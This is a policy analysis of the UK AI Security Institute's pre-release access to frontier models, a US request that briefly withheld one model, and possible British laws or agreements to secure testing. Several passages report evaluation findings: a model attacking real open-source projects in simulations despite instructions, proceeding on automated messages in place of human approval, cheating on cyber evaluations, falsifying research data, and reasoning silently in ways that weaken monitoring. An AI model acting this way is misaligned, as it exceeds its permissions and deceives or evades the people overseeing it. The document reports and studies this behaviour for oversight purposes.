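About a month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anyone relying on the April results alone would have underestimated the model.

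### GPT-6 Astra

AISI built a new simulation to see whether Astra would attack people and projects outside a hacking exercise. In each run, Astra faced a hard exercise that earlier attempts had failed, and it seemed to have internet access by accident. AISI based the simulation on recent cases of models attacking real open-source software projects, including its own July incident.

Astra carried out attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, even when it had recognised them as such.

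It is hard to know how far these results apply outside a simulation. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes spotted real mistakes in them. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nobody could be hurt, the results would be much less worrying. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card.

AISI also found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research in its simulated AI company. But its tests suggested that the length of problem Astra could solve without writing out any reasoning had grown about tenfold. That makes the model harder to supervise, because the people and programs that monitor it have less reasoning to read.

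After the launch, AISI's fuller report of 28 September put the rate of supply-chain attacks in its simulations at 29.2%, compared with the 12% available on launch day (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The two figures may come from different scenarios or ways of counting, so they don't show that the early test missed more than half of the attacks.

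OpenAI made large changes before it launched Astra, but it attributes them to its own findings. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. That month it also disclosed that it had paused some training of its upcoming models for two weeks while it hardened its research systems and expanded monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

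For the launch, OpenAI added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions while it works for customers and can stop a conversation. It might well catch the behaviour AISI observed. But OpenAI attributes the addition to its experience of using Astra internally and does not mention AISI's test as a reason. The clearest published case of AISI changing a product before launch is still its work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

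### How a US review uses up the time: an illustration

Suppose a developer has a model ready for outside testing 28 days before a fixed launch date, and needs the last 7 days to repair faults and check the repairs. If AISI starts at the same time as the American testers, it has 21 days to find faults the developer can still fix.

If AISI has to wait for a 14-day US review, it still has 14 days before the launch, but only 7 before the repairs have to begin. The wait uses up half the window and two-thirds of AISI's useful time.

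| Length of US review | Days left for AISI before launch | Days left in which a finding can still lead to a repair |
|---|---|---|
| None, or at the same time as AISI's test | 28 | 21 |
| 7 days | 21 | 14 |
| 14 days | 14 | 7 |
| 21 days | 7 | 0 |
| 28 days | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, but the window is realistic. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after its 7 August announcement, although that doesn't show how long any outside tester had the model. The American review could also take longer than in the example, since the June executive order allows the government up to 30 days.

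A developer could avoid the problem by postponing the launch or providing the model for testing earlier. OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 by about two weeks when Washington asked. A company seems less likely to delay a product so that a foreign government can finish its tests.

### If AISI starts some days late

AISI could do useful work in a week. Apollo got results on Astra in three days, but warned that they were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the period was so short. If AISI started late, it would probably run its standard tests and cut the slower work. Even under the existing arrangement, it did not have time to finish one set of tests on Astra. Repeated attacks on safeguards would be affected most, because the developer has to make a repair after each round before AISI can attack again.

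Staffing would make this worse because big developers tend to launch models close together, as they did with Mythos 5.1 and Astra. If Washington had finished reviewing both in the same week, AISI would have had to test them simultaneously or choose between them. AISI would also find an unpredictable start harder to plan for than a late one.

Testing later has some advantages. AISI would test a version closer to the one customers get, which matters because a new checkpoint can double a model's success rate on a range, as happened with Mythos Preview. The American testers might also have found the obvious faults already, so AISI could concentrate on the harder ones if someone told it what the Americans had found.

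### If AISI starts only at release

If AISI had to wait until release, it would lose the chance to get faults fixed before anyone could exploit them. The weaknesses it found in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, for example, might have been in products already on sale. Developers can change safeguards after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but a criminal who found the same weakness in the first few days could exploit it until it was fixed.

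The British government would also lose its early warning, and software makers would have less time to fix flaws the model finds in testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during one evaluation, and that the company was still disclosing them to the software's maintainers. If a British test uncovered a similar flaw only after launch, attackers could already be using the same model to look for it.

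AISI could still do much of its work, though. It published its full report on Astra weeks after the launch, and such reports help track the trend whenever they come out. In 2026, AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. Testing a model two weeks late would hardly affect that estimate.

AISI would still need the developer's help to test a model after release. As an ordinary customer, it would get the model with its classifiers on and could learn much less about how the model behaves without them. If the developer released a model only to selected American organisations, AISI would have no access on release day unless it was also included.

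### If AISI never gets the model

Mythos 5.1 is the one documented example of such a loss. AISI had discovered Mythos 5's attacks on real people in July but couldn't check whether Mythos 5.1 behaved the same way. Fable 5.1 would have been a poor substitute because its classifiers block much of the relevant work.

The immediate danger to Britain was probably small, since criminals couldn't buy Mythos 5.1 either. Britain mostly lost a forecast of what criminals might be able to do later. AISI estimated in July that models anyone can download match the cyber ability of closed ones after four to seven months. If that lag holds, British defenders could have learned from a September test of Mythos 5.1 roughly what criminals might be able to download between January and April 2027. Missing one model leaves a gap in that forecast, and missing several in a row would make it unreliable just when British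 officials needed to decide which systems to protect first.

### Could other testers find the same faults?

Other testers could often do the same work. CAISI has testing agreements with the same developers, and private companies such as Irregular are also good at it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but no attack succeeded against a fully hardened target.

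The four private companies that attacked Astra's safeguards for OpenAI could see which layer had blocked an attempt, which let them search for weak points more systematically than a customer could. None found a bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The system card contains no AISI results on Astra's hacking or biological abilities, and anyone in Whitehall could learn about those abilities from what OpenAI, Irregular and SecureBio had published.

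The tests of Astra's behaviour are a better argument for AISI. In OpenAI's own test, a model faced a very hard hacking task and could cheat by attacking a target planted nearby. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attack on that target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. Apollo found that in one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. A reader would conclude from these two results that Astra behaved much better than Sol.

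AISI found the opposite in its simulations, where Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The tests measure different behaviour, so all three results can be right, but only AISI's showed a case in which the newer model was worse. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the 12% figure to argue that OpenAI had trained away particular symptoms and left the underlying problem. One simulated test can't establish that, but without it OpenAI's critics would have had a weaker case, and OpenAI would have had less reason to answer them.

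CAISI might have found the same thing, but it has published no results on Astra, so outsiders can't compare the two institutes' work on that model. That is a reason to want a second government tester, particularly one that publishes its results.

AISI can also compare developers with one another, which a company testing its own model cannot do. In July it found that every model it tested tried to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that, after testing GPT-5.5, AISI suggested recent gains in hacking ability were not confined to one family of models. Private testers can make such comparisons only if they have similar access to each model. Apollo had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of GPT-5.5,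 an older model, because it couldn't see Sol's reasoning.

CAISI is probably the closest substitute for AISI, and under the 2024 memorandum it could share its findings with London. But those findings would cover only what CAISI thought to test. When the NCSC worries about a particular kind of British system, AISI can run a new test if it has access to the model. Otherwise, British officials would have to ask Washington or the developer to run the test, and then wait for the results.

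## Why did Washington reverse the request in October?

None of the October accounts includes a White House explanation for dropping the request. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, while Reuters saw a softer American position on AI safety. There is more evidence for the lobbying, because Narayan told Parliament the next day that Britain had been working with the US government on AISI's access. AISI seems to have regained access, since its December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* covers a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model it had missed.

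| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for common AI standards at the UN and meets President Trump there |
| 24 September | Politico reports the request |
| 25 September | A British official confirms Politico's report to Bloomberg |
| 1 October | AISI announces that it can resume most of its evaluations |
| 9 October | Trump's AI task force announces that developers must report security incidents |
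| 11 October | The Telegraph reports the reversal |
| 12 October | Narayan tells Parliament that AISI is testing the latest models |
| 13 October | MPs question the developers and AISI |

### What the Telegraph reported

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give the British government early access to their models for safety testing. Reuters, in The Straits Times, attributed the news to the Telegraph without independently confirming it. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

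Reuters, Kommersant and Butcher all repeated the Telegraph's story without identifying its source. The source was probably someone in the British government. According to Butcher, the Telegraph also knew what Narayan would announce in a speech in London the next day, and newspapers usually get such previews from the minister's own side. A British official would know whether AISI could expect models again, but would know less about why Washington had reversed the request and would have good reason to credit the minister.

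Kommersant and Butcher both list Google alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Telegraph apparently named all three. Two separate retellings are unlikely to contain the same mistake, which makes it somewhat more plausible that the White House had approached Google too.

It is less clear what Washington gave up. According to Politico, the September request let the companies share a model with AISI once American officials had tested it. The October accounts mention no remaining conditions, but they don't say that Britain may now test at the same time as the Americans. "Early access" means access before the public release, so the Reuters account would still be accurate if a developer gave a model to the US government first, to AISI a week or two later and to customers after that.

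The Telegraph article's URL contains the words "first look", which more likely means access before customers than access before Washington. None of the three retellings mentions the August framework for reviewing closed models. If that framework still applied, some form of US-first review may have continued.

### Narayan's lobbying

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to the House of Commons on 12 October, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government had been "working closely with the labs and the US government" over the previous few weeks so that AISI could "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. He said this work included a gathering of leading AI developers that the King held at Dumfries House in Scotland, and discussions at the UN General Assembly in New York. In a press release the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing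 AI risks*, the Cabinet Office (2026) also credited work with developers and the US government.

After more than two weeks of anonymous sources, Narayan's statement came close to officially confirming that there had been a dispute. A minister would have little need to work with Washington to keep AISI's access unless Washington had some say in it. But the statement mentions neither the White House request nor Mythos 5.1, and Narayan did not claim to have changed anyone's mind. The word "retain" was also tactful, since AISI had already gone without one model.

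The effort may have begun before Politico's story. Burnham met Trump at UN headquarters on 22 September, according to a photo caption in Stan's report of the request, and the story appeared two days later. Narayan did not write whether Burnham raised the matter with Trump. If Narayan listed the two settings in order, the Dumfries House gathering came before the UN meeting. An early start would make sense, because AISI must have known by the first days of September that it didn't have Mythos 5.1.

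Britain had good reason to press hard. According to Kommersant, the Telegraph called the White House decision a serious blow to Burnham's attempt to make Britain a world leader in AI regulation. Narayan also had some standing to make Britain's case. He said in his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), that Burnham had given him a seat at the cabinet table because Britain takes AI seriously.

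Britain's earlier lobbying had gone badly. After the export control directive in June, Keir Starmer's government spent days asking Washington for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* quoted a Telegraph source as saying Britain had "zero chance" of special treatment. Administration officials indicated they were more likely to relax the controls for everyone, which is roughly what happened with Fable 5 at the end of June.

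Britain was asking for much less in the autumn than in June. An exemption in June would have meant singling out one country in a legal order that covered every foreigner. The White House's September request was informal and concerned one institute, so officials could drop it with a few telephone calls. The October reversal is therefore not strong evidence that Britain had gained influence in Washington since June. None of the accounts mentions a British concession.

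### Had Washington softened?

Reuters presented the reversal as a sign of "a softer stance by the Trump administration on international AI safety efforts". It said Trump's opposition to binding safety requirements appeared to be shifting, and cited a 9 October rule from his new AI task force that requires developers to report security incidents involving their models.

The rule was a change from the administration's June executive order and August framework, which were both voluntary. But it put a duty on American developers, and Reuters doesn't connect it with foreign testers. An administration more worried about dangerous models might welcome AISI's findings. It might equally want to examine the models itself first, the position the senior official had defended to Politico in September.

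AI companies had recently signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in Washington, with Trump presiding. Butcher calls the accord a form of self-regulation and cites it as evidence that Trump still wanted developers largely to police themselves. Within a short period, the administration had introduced one requirement and celebrated a voluntary alternative, so it is hard to see a single trend in its approach to binding rules.

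A general softening isn't necessary to explain the reversal, though. If companies are supposed to police themselves, they can reasonably choose their own outside testers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen AISI long before September. Letting them use AISI again is at least as consistent with the accord as with the incident rule.

The reversal also fits Trump's dislike of international oversight. Kommersant recalls his remark that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. AISI is a national body that tests models by agreement with their developers. Burnham's proposal was much closer to what Trump had rejected, because he pledged at the UN to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue common international safety standards. Washington could allow AISI's testing without changing its position on common standards.

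Butcher called the restored access "a big win for the UK" but predicted that Burnham's government would be "immediately at loggerheads" with Washington over regulation. Narayan's speech the next day gave that prediction some support, since he said AI would be a central focus of the G20 presidency and promised new protections at home.

Three more ordinary explanations are also plausible, though no source supports any of them. American testers may have finished with the models they wanted to see first, in which case the hold would have ended because it had served its purpose, and "reversal" would be too strong a word. AISI's announcement on 1 October that it had made its test environment safer may have reassured someone in Washington. Or, after Politico reported the request, officials may have decided that a small head start wasn't worth a public quarrel with an ally.

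The lobbying remains the best-documented explanation. Narayan's statement shows that Britain worked with the US government on access, and AISI was testing the latest models by the time he made it. The statement doesn't show which argument worked or whether Washington already planned to drop the request.

### What people in Britain said

British ministers said little publicly about the request while it was in force. Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, relayed Narayan's interview with Fortune four days after Politico's story. Asked about a former Anthropic researcher's warning, Narayan said that the risks had grown and that countries must build their defences, because testing was not enough. This was a sensible position for a minister whose testers might soon lose access to models, and it avoided a public argument with the people he was lobbying.

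He was similarly careful in his written statement on 12 October. He argued that government must be able to understand the risks of AI for itself "rather than relying solely on the companies developing them", but did not mention that Britain also relied on the White House, as the events of September had shown.

Breese (2026) reported on 8 October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the British government was presenting itself as a global leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Ministers could agree more easily on access for AISI, since they could want the testing to continue whatever they thought of new rules.

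MPs took up the matter two days after the Telegraph's report. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing on 13 October with three panels. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions, including on how they work with AISI. AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said afterwards that AI companies could not have the "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

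In its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises AISI's work as invaluable but warns that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". The committee lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The report came out five weeks after Washington had reportedly backed down, so the MPs evidently did not think the reversal had solved the problem.

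Cavanaugh and Camilleri had reached a similar view the day before. They concluded that AISI could no longer take its privileged access for granted, because that access depends on the developers' goodwill, which was "no longer certain". They also pointed out the awkward contrast between the White House's request to withhold models from a government tester and calls that same month by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for governments to "pace the frontier".

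Nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic had become less willing to work with AISI. But the White House request in September raised doubts about whether a willing company could keep cooperating when its own government objected.

Geoffrey Irving, whom Butcher describes as a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the leading companies' security was too weak to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Irving was not commenting on the request, but if he is right, keeping a model from AISI for a few weeks gives American networks little protection.

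### Did AISI get its access back?

Outsiders can't easily check which models AISI has, because the British government normally won't say. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

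In a written statement on 12 October, Narayan confirmed that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". This is good evidence that AISI was testing a new American-owned model the day after the Telegraph's story. It is weaker evidence that Washington had reversed the request, because Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model and only OpenAI and Anthropic are confirmed to have received the request. AISI may never have lost access to Google's models. Narayan did not name an OpenAI or Anthropic model, although that would have been the simplest way to show that the dispute was over.

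For Anthropic, the best evidence is AISI's December report. Anthropic must have given AISI the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 or arranged the access, because customers could not have supplied it. Mythos 5.2 is the next version in the same line as the model at the centre of the dispute, so if Washington had still objected to British testing of Anthropic's strongest models, it would probably have held this one back. The access doesn't show whether American testers had the model first.

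Ministers have not named an OpenAI model that AISI received after 11 October, so their statements don't show whether AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. There is less reason for doubt in OpenAI's case, though, because it had let AISI test the original GPT-6 Astra before launch.

The Foreign Office gave a more general assurance on 3 December. David Reed, a Conservative MP, had asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to the Americans about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model and about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI. In the reply, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the minister Chris Elmore wrote that AISI has strong relationships with Anthropic and other developers and "continues to test the world's most capable models" before release.

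Elmore's answer is evidence that pre-release testing was going on in December, and the mention of Anthropic is reassuring. But "continues" suggests unbroken testing, although Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing it first. The Cabinet Office had used the same verb in September, just after that release. "The world's most capable models" also need not mean all of them.

Neither Narayan nor Elmore mentioned Mythos 5.1, and neither Butcher nor Kommersant reports that Anthropic supplied it after the reversal. AISI may have received it quietly in October. But once AISI had Mythos 5.2, the older version would mainly have helped it track how the models' behaviour was changing.

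## Could Britain secure access that does not depend on Washington?

Britain probably can't secure fully independent access. A law could require companies to let AISI test any model they want to sell in Britain. Such a law would have made the September request harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to accept. But no British law can lift an American export restriction, and the US government would have to sign any agreement that ruled one out. By early December 2026 Britain had neither a testing law nor such an agreement.

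| Route | Position in early December 2026 | Would it have given AISI Claude Mythos 5.1 before release? |
|---|---|---|
| British law requiring tests before sale | Opposed by the business secretary | Only if it also covered models not sold in Britain |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | In its final exchanges between Commons and Lords | No |
| Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill | A private member's bill, due before Parliament in September | No |
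| UK-US agreement on the order of testing | No public proposal | Probably, if Washington had kept to it |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers due to start in August 2026 | No |

### A British testing law

AISI has no legal power to obtain a model. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer terms. According to ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, the government also promised to make AISI a statutory body. More than two years after that speech, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

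Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law on independent testing in a BBC interview on 6 December, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that Britain might lose access to foreign technology if it regulated alone, and that British laws could do little to restrain an industry based mainly in the United States and China. The government would rather agree common safeguards with other countries during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, including a proposed "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

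Ministers have not ruled out all legislation, though. Burnham has kept the option of introducing protections before the international talks finish, and Narayan promised in the Cabinet Office's October press release to "legislate wherever necessary".

The day before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before commercial release. She compared this with safety assessments of aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter does not report that she asked for a British law, but it would be hard to make such testing an established requirement without a law in some country.

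Others have asked for a regulator. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* describes a proposal for a body that could compel access for testing, set conditions for a model's release and intervene when it found harm. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI is no substitute for a regulator because it can only advise a developer to reduce a risk. ControlAI proposes making AISI the regulator and having it license developers whose models exceed set levels of computing power and general ability.

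A testing law would have to set a minimum testing period, cover versions without safeguards, and specify how AISI must secure those versions. If the law required only "access", a developer could comply by supplying the ordinary commercial version a day before launch, which is less than AISI already gets by consent.

### If a developer kept the model out of Britain

A law that applied only to models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations, so the regulator would have had no British launch to delay.

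Parliament could instead apply the duty to the company, so that any developer selling one frontier model in Britain had to submit all its frontier models. Or it could treat products built on the same underlying model as one model. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sold to the public, was the same model as Mythos 5.1 with extra classifiers, so selling Fable in Britain could have triggered a duty to submit both.

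If Anthropic had still refused, the regulator could have fined it or suspended sales of Fable 5.1. A fine would work only if Anthropic valued its British business enough to pay it. A suspension would deprive British companies of a leading model that some use to find flaws in their own software. A minister might well hesitate to suspend it over a different model that no one in Britain could buy.

The regulator would have more influence over London-based Google DeepMind. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Its November report still recommends action on the lack of powers to access models or stop a release. Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, so a formal reply should come in January 2027.

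A testing law would also make it more costly for a company to comply with a White House request. In September, keeping a model from AISI delayed no launch. If AISI had to test a model before its British release, a long American review would delay sales in Britain too, so the developer would have a commercial reason to ask Washington to let both governments test at once. But the developer could also launch in America first and in Britain some weeks later. AISI would then get its test, but criminals elsewhere might already be using the model.

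### The bills before Parliament

Neither of the two bills that British politicians have connected with advanced AI would, on the published descriptions, give AISI access to unreleased models.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and water. Regulated organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The reports would go to both the regulators and the NCSC.

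Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering additions to the bill on AI, such as ways to identify and report near misses and to learn from AI incidents. A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with the detail left to secondary legislation and consultation with industry.

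Smith (2026) reads the new clause much more broadly in an UnHerd opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On this reading, if a British energy company or data centre relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require it to test them, and penalise it for refusing.

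Even if Smith is right, the power would first apply to a model that a British organisation already used. Ministers might later try to extend it to the same developer's next model, but they haven't given that as its purpose. Reynolds was still arguing against a testing law seven weeks after the government tabled the clause, which suggests he didn't think the clause had created one.

The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. Whatever its final wording, the bill could not have affected a decision that Anthropic made by 1 September.

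*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 4 September 2026) reported that ministers were also exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. That might let Britain keep a dangerous model out of the country, but it would not give AISI access to one for testing.

ControlAI drafted the other bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present on 8 September. As Jones describes it, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it illegal to develop superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to track and limit systems that might lead to it.

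Tracking such systems could involve testing models, but Jones does not mention requiring American developers to submit theirs. A ban on development in Britain also would not stop Anthropic from building its models in California. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, and this one goes well beyond the testing law that Reynolds opposes.

### An agreement on who tests when

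The British and American governments could agree in writing on the order of testing, since their 2024 memorandum, as published, has no rule on it. They might agree that AISI receives each model at the same time as CAISI, or no more than a week later. The agreement could also require Washington to give reasons for any longer delay, and cover models released only to selected organisations.

Neither government has publicly proposed such terms. The Manchester Compact comes closest, because Burnham wants it to cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification. But as a G20 text, it would have to satisfy China, Russia and an American president who dislikes international rules on AI, so it seems unlikely to include a timetable that favours one British institute.

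An agreement with Washington is the only route that deals directly with export controls. The US Commerce Department could commit in advance to license AISI's access, so that a sudden order against foreign users would not automatically shut out British testers. It made exceptions for Britain in April 2024, when it removed many licence requirements for exports to Britain and Australia as part of AUKUS, the three countries' defence pact.

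Such an agreement would probably have got AISI an early look at Mythos 5.1, if the White House request was the reason it didn't get one. To block that access, ONCD would have had to break a written commitment to a close ally instead of quietly asking two companies for a favour. Britain could plan around the access, but the memorandum would be non-binding, so this or a later administration could end it and Britain would have no legal remedy.

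### The EU's AI Act

The EU already has the kind of legal powers that British campaigners want. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model and request access to it, including its source code. It can do this when a developer's documents are not enough to show that the company is following the rules, or to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

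The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Under its timetable, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, about a month before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

The Act has limited reach over unreleased models. It covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, but exempts research, testing and development before that point. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set threshold of training computation, which can happen before release. The developer must also assess the model's risks, but it can sell the model without waiting for the Commission to test it.

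Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Europe, so the Commission would have had difficulty demanding access to it. It might have argued that the sale of Fable 5.1 put the underlying model on the market, but only after the release. Britain is not an EU member, so it has no right to share the Commission's access. It could copy the Act and add a requirement for testing before sale, which American companies might find easier to accept than an entirely different system.

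### When a duty to share meets an American restriction

Suppose British law required a developer to give AISI a new model 21 days before launching it in Britain, and the White House then asked the developer to wait for an American review. The developer could lawfully refuse, and the statute would give it a good reason to. Washington might back down, as it did in October without any such law.

The Commerce Department could order the developer not to give foreigners access without a licence, as it did to Anthropic in June. If the developer then obeyed Britain, it would risk criminal penalties in the United States, where it has its headquarters, most of its staff and its computers. It would almost certainly obey Washington instead, and either pay the British penalty or withdraw the model from Britain. The European Commission would face the same problem, because June's order had no exception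 for European officials.

If Parliament required companies to give the Institute access to their models, it could excuse them when a foreign government forbids it. That would be fair to the companies, but it would let Washington suspend the British requirement by issuing an order. Without the exception, Britain would punish companies for obeying their own government and could lose the models altogether.

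Even so, a duty would be of some use because it would force Washington either to drop its informal request or to issue a formal order. A company could challenge an order in court, and the White House would have to defend it to an ally. The September request was easy for Washington to make partly because it avoided both. But a duty might also provoke the administration into issuing the order and applying it to British customers as well as AISI.

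### The case for keeping access voluntary

Some evidence supports Reynolds's warning about lost access. Smith cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so something other than such a law must explain its 7%, perhaps data protection rules or ordinary commercial decisions. The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a better guide to how many releases stricter rules might delay or block, though the AI Act is only one of several differences between them.

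A law could also reduce the access that companies give AISI voluntarily. Companies have shown it internal monitors and experimental versions that a regulator might struggle to describe in a legal demand, let alone obtain promptly. A company that expected AISI's findings to lead to a fine would have reason to show it less. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI independent but keeping it a technical body with no regulatory role. Parliament could do that and still give a separate regulator the power to demand access. The regulator would call on AISI's testers when a company refused to cooperate.

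AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1 under a voluntary system, which weakens the case for keeping access voluntary, including Reynolds's warning that Britain might lose access to models if it passed a law. But the same system seems to have restored AISI's access within weeks, and a legal dispute might not have ended as quickly.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access. They want it to help British testing companies become trusted suppliers, especially for critical infrastructure, and to do more research on how to verify what developers and AI agents have done. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Much of this work could continue while Washington held a model back. It would also give AISI more to offer its partners, although AISI's usefulness to Anthropic did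 not get it access to Mythos 5.1.
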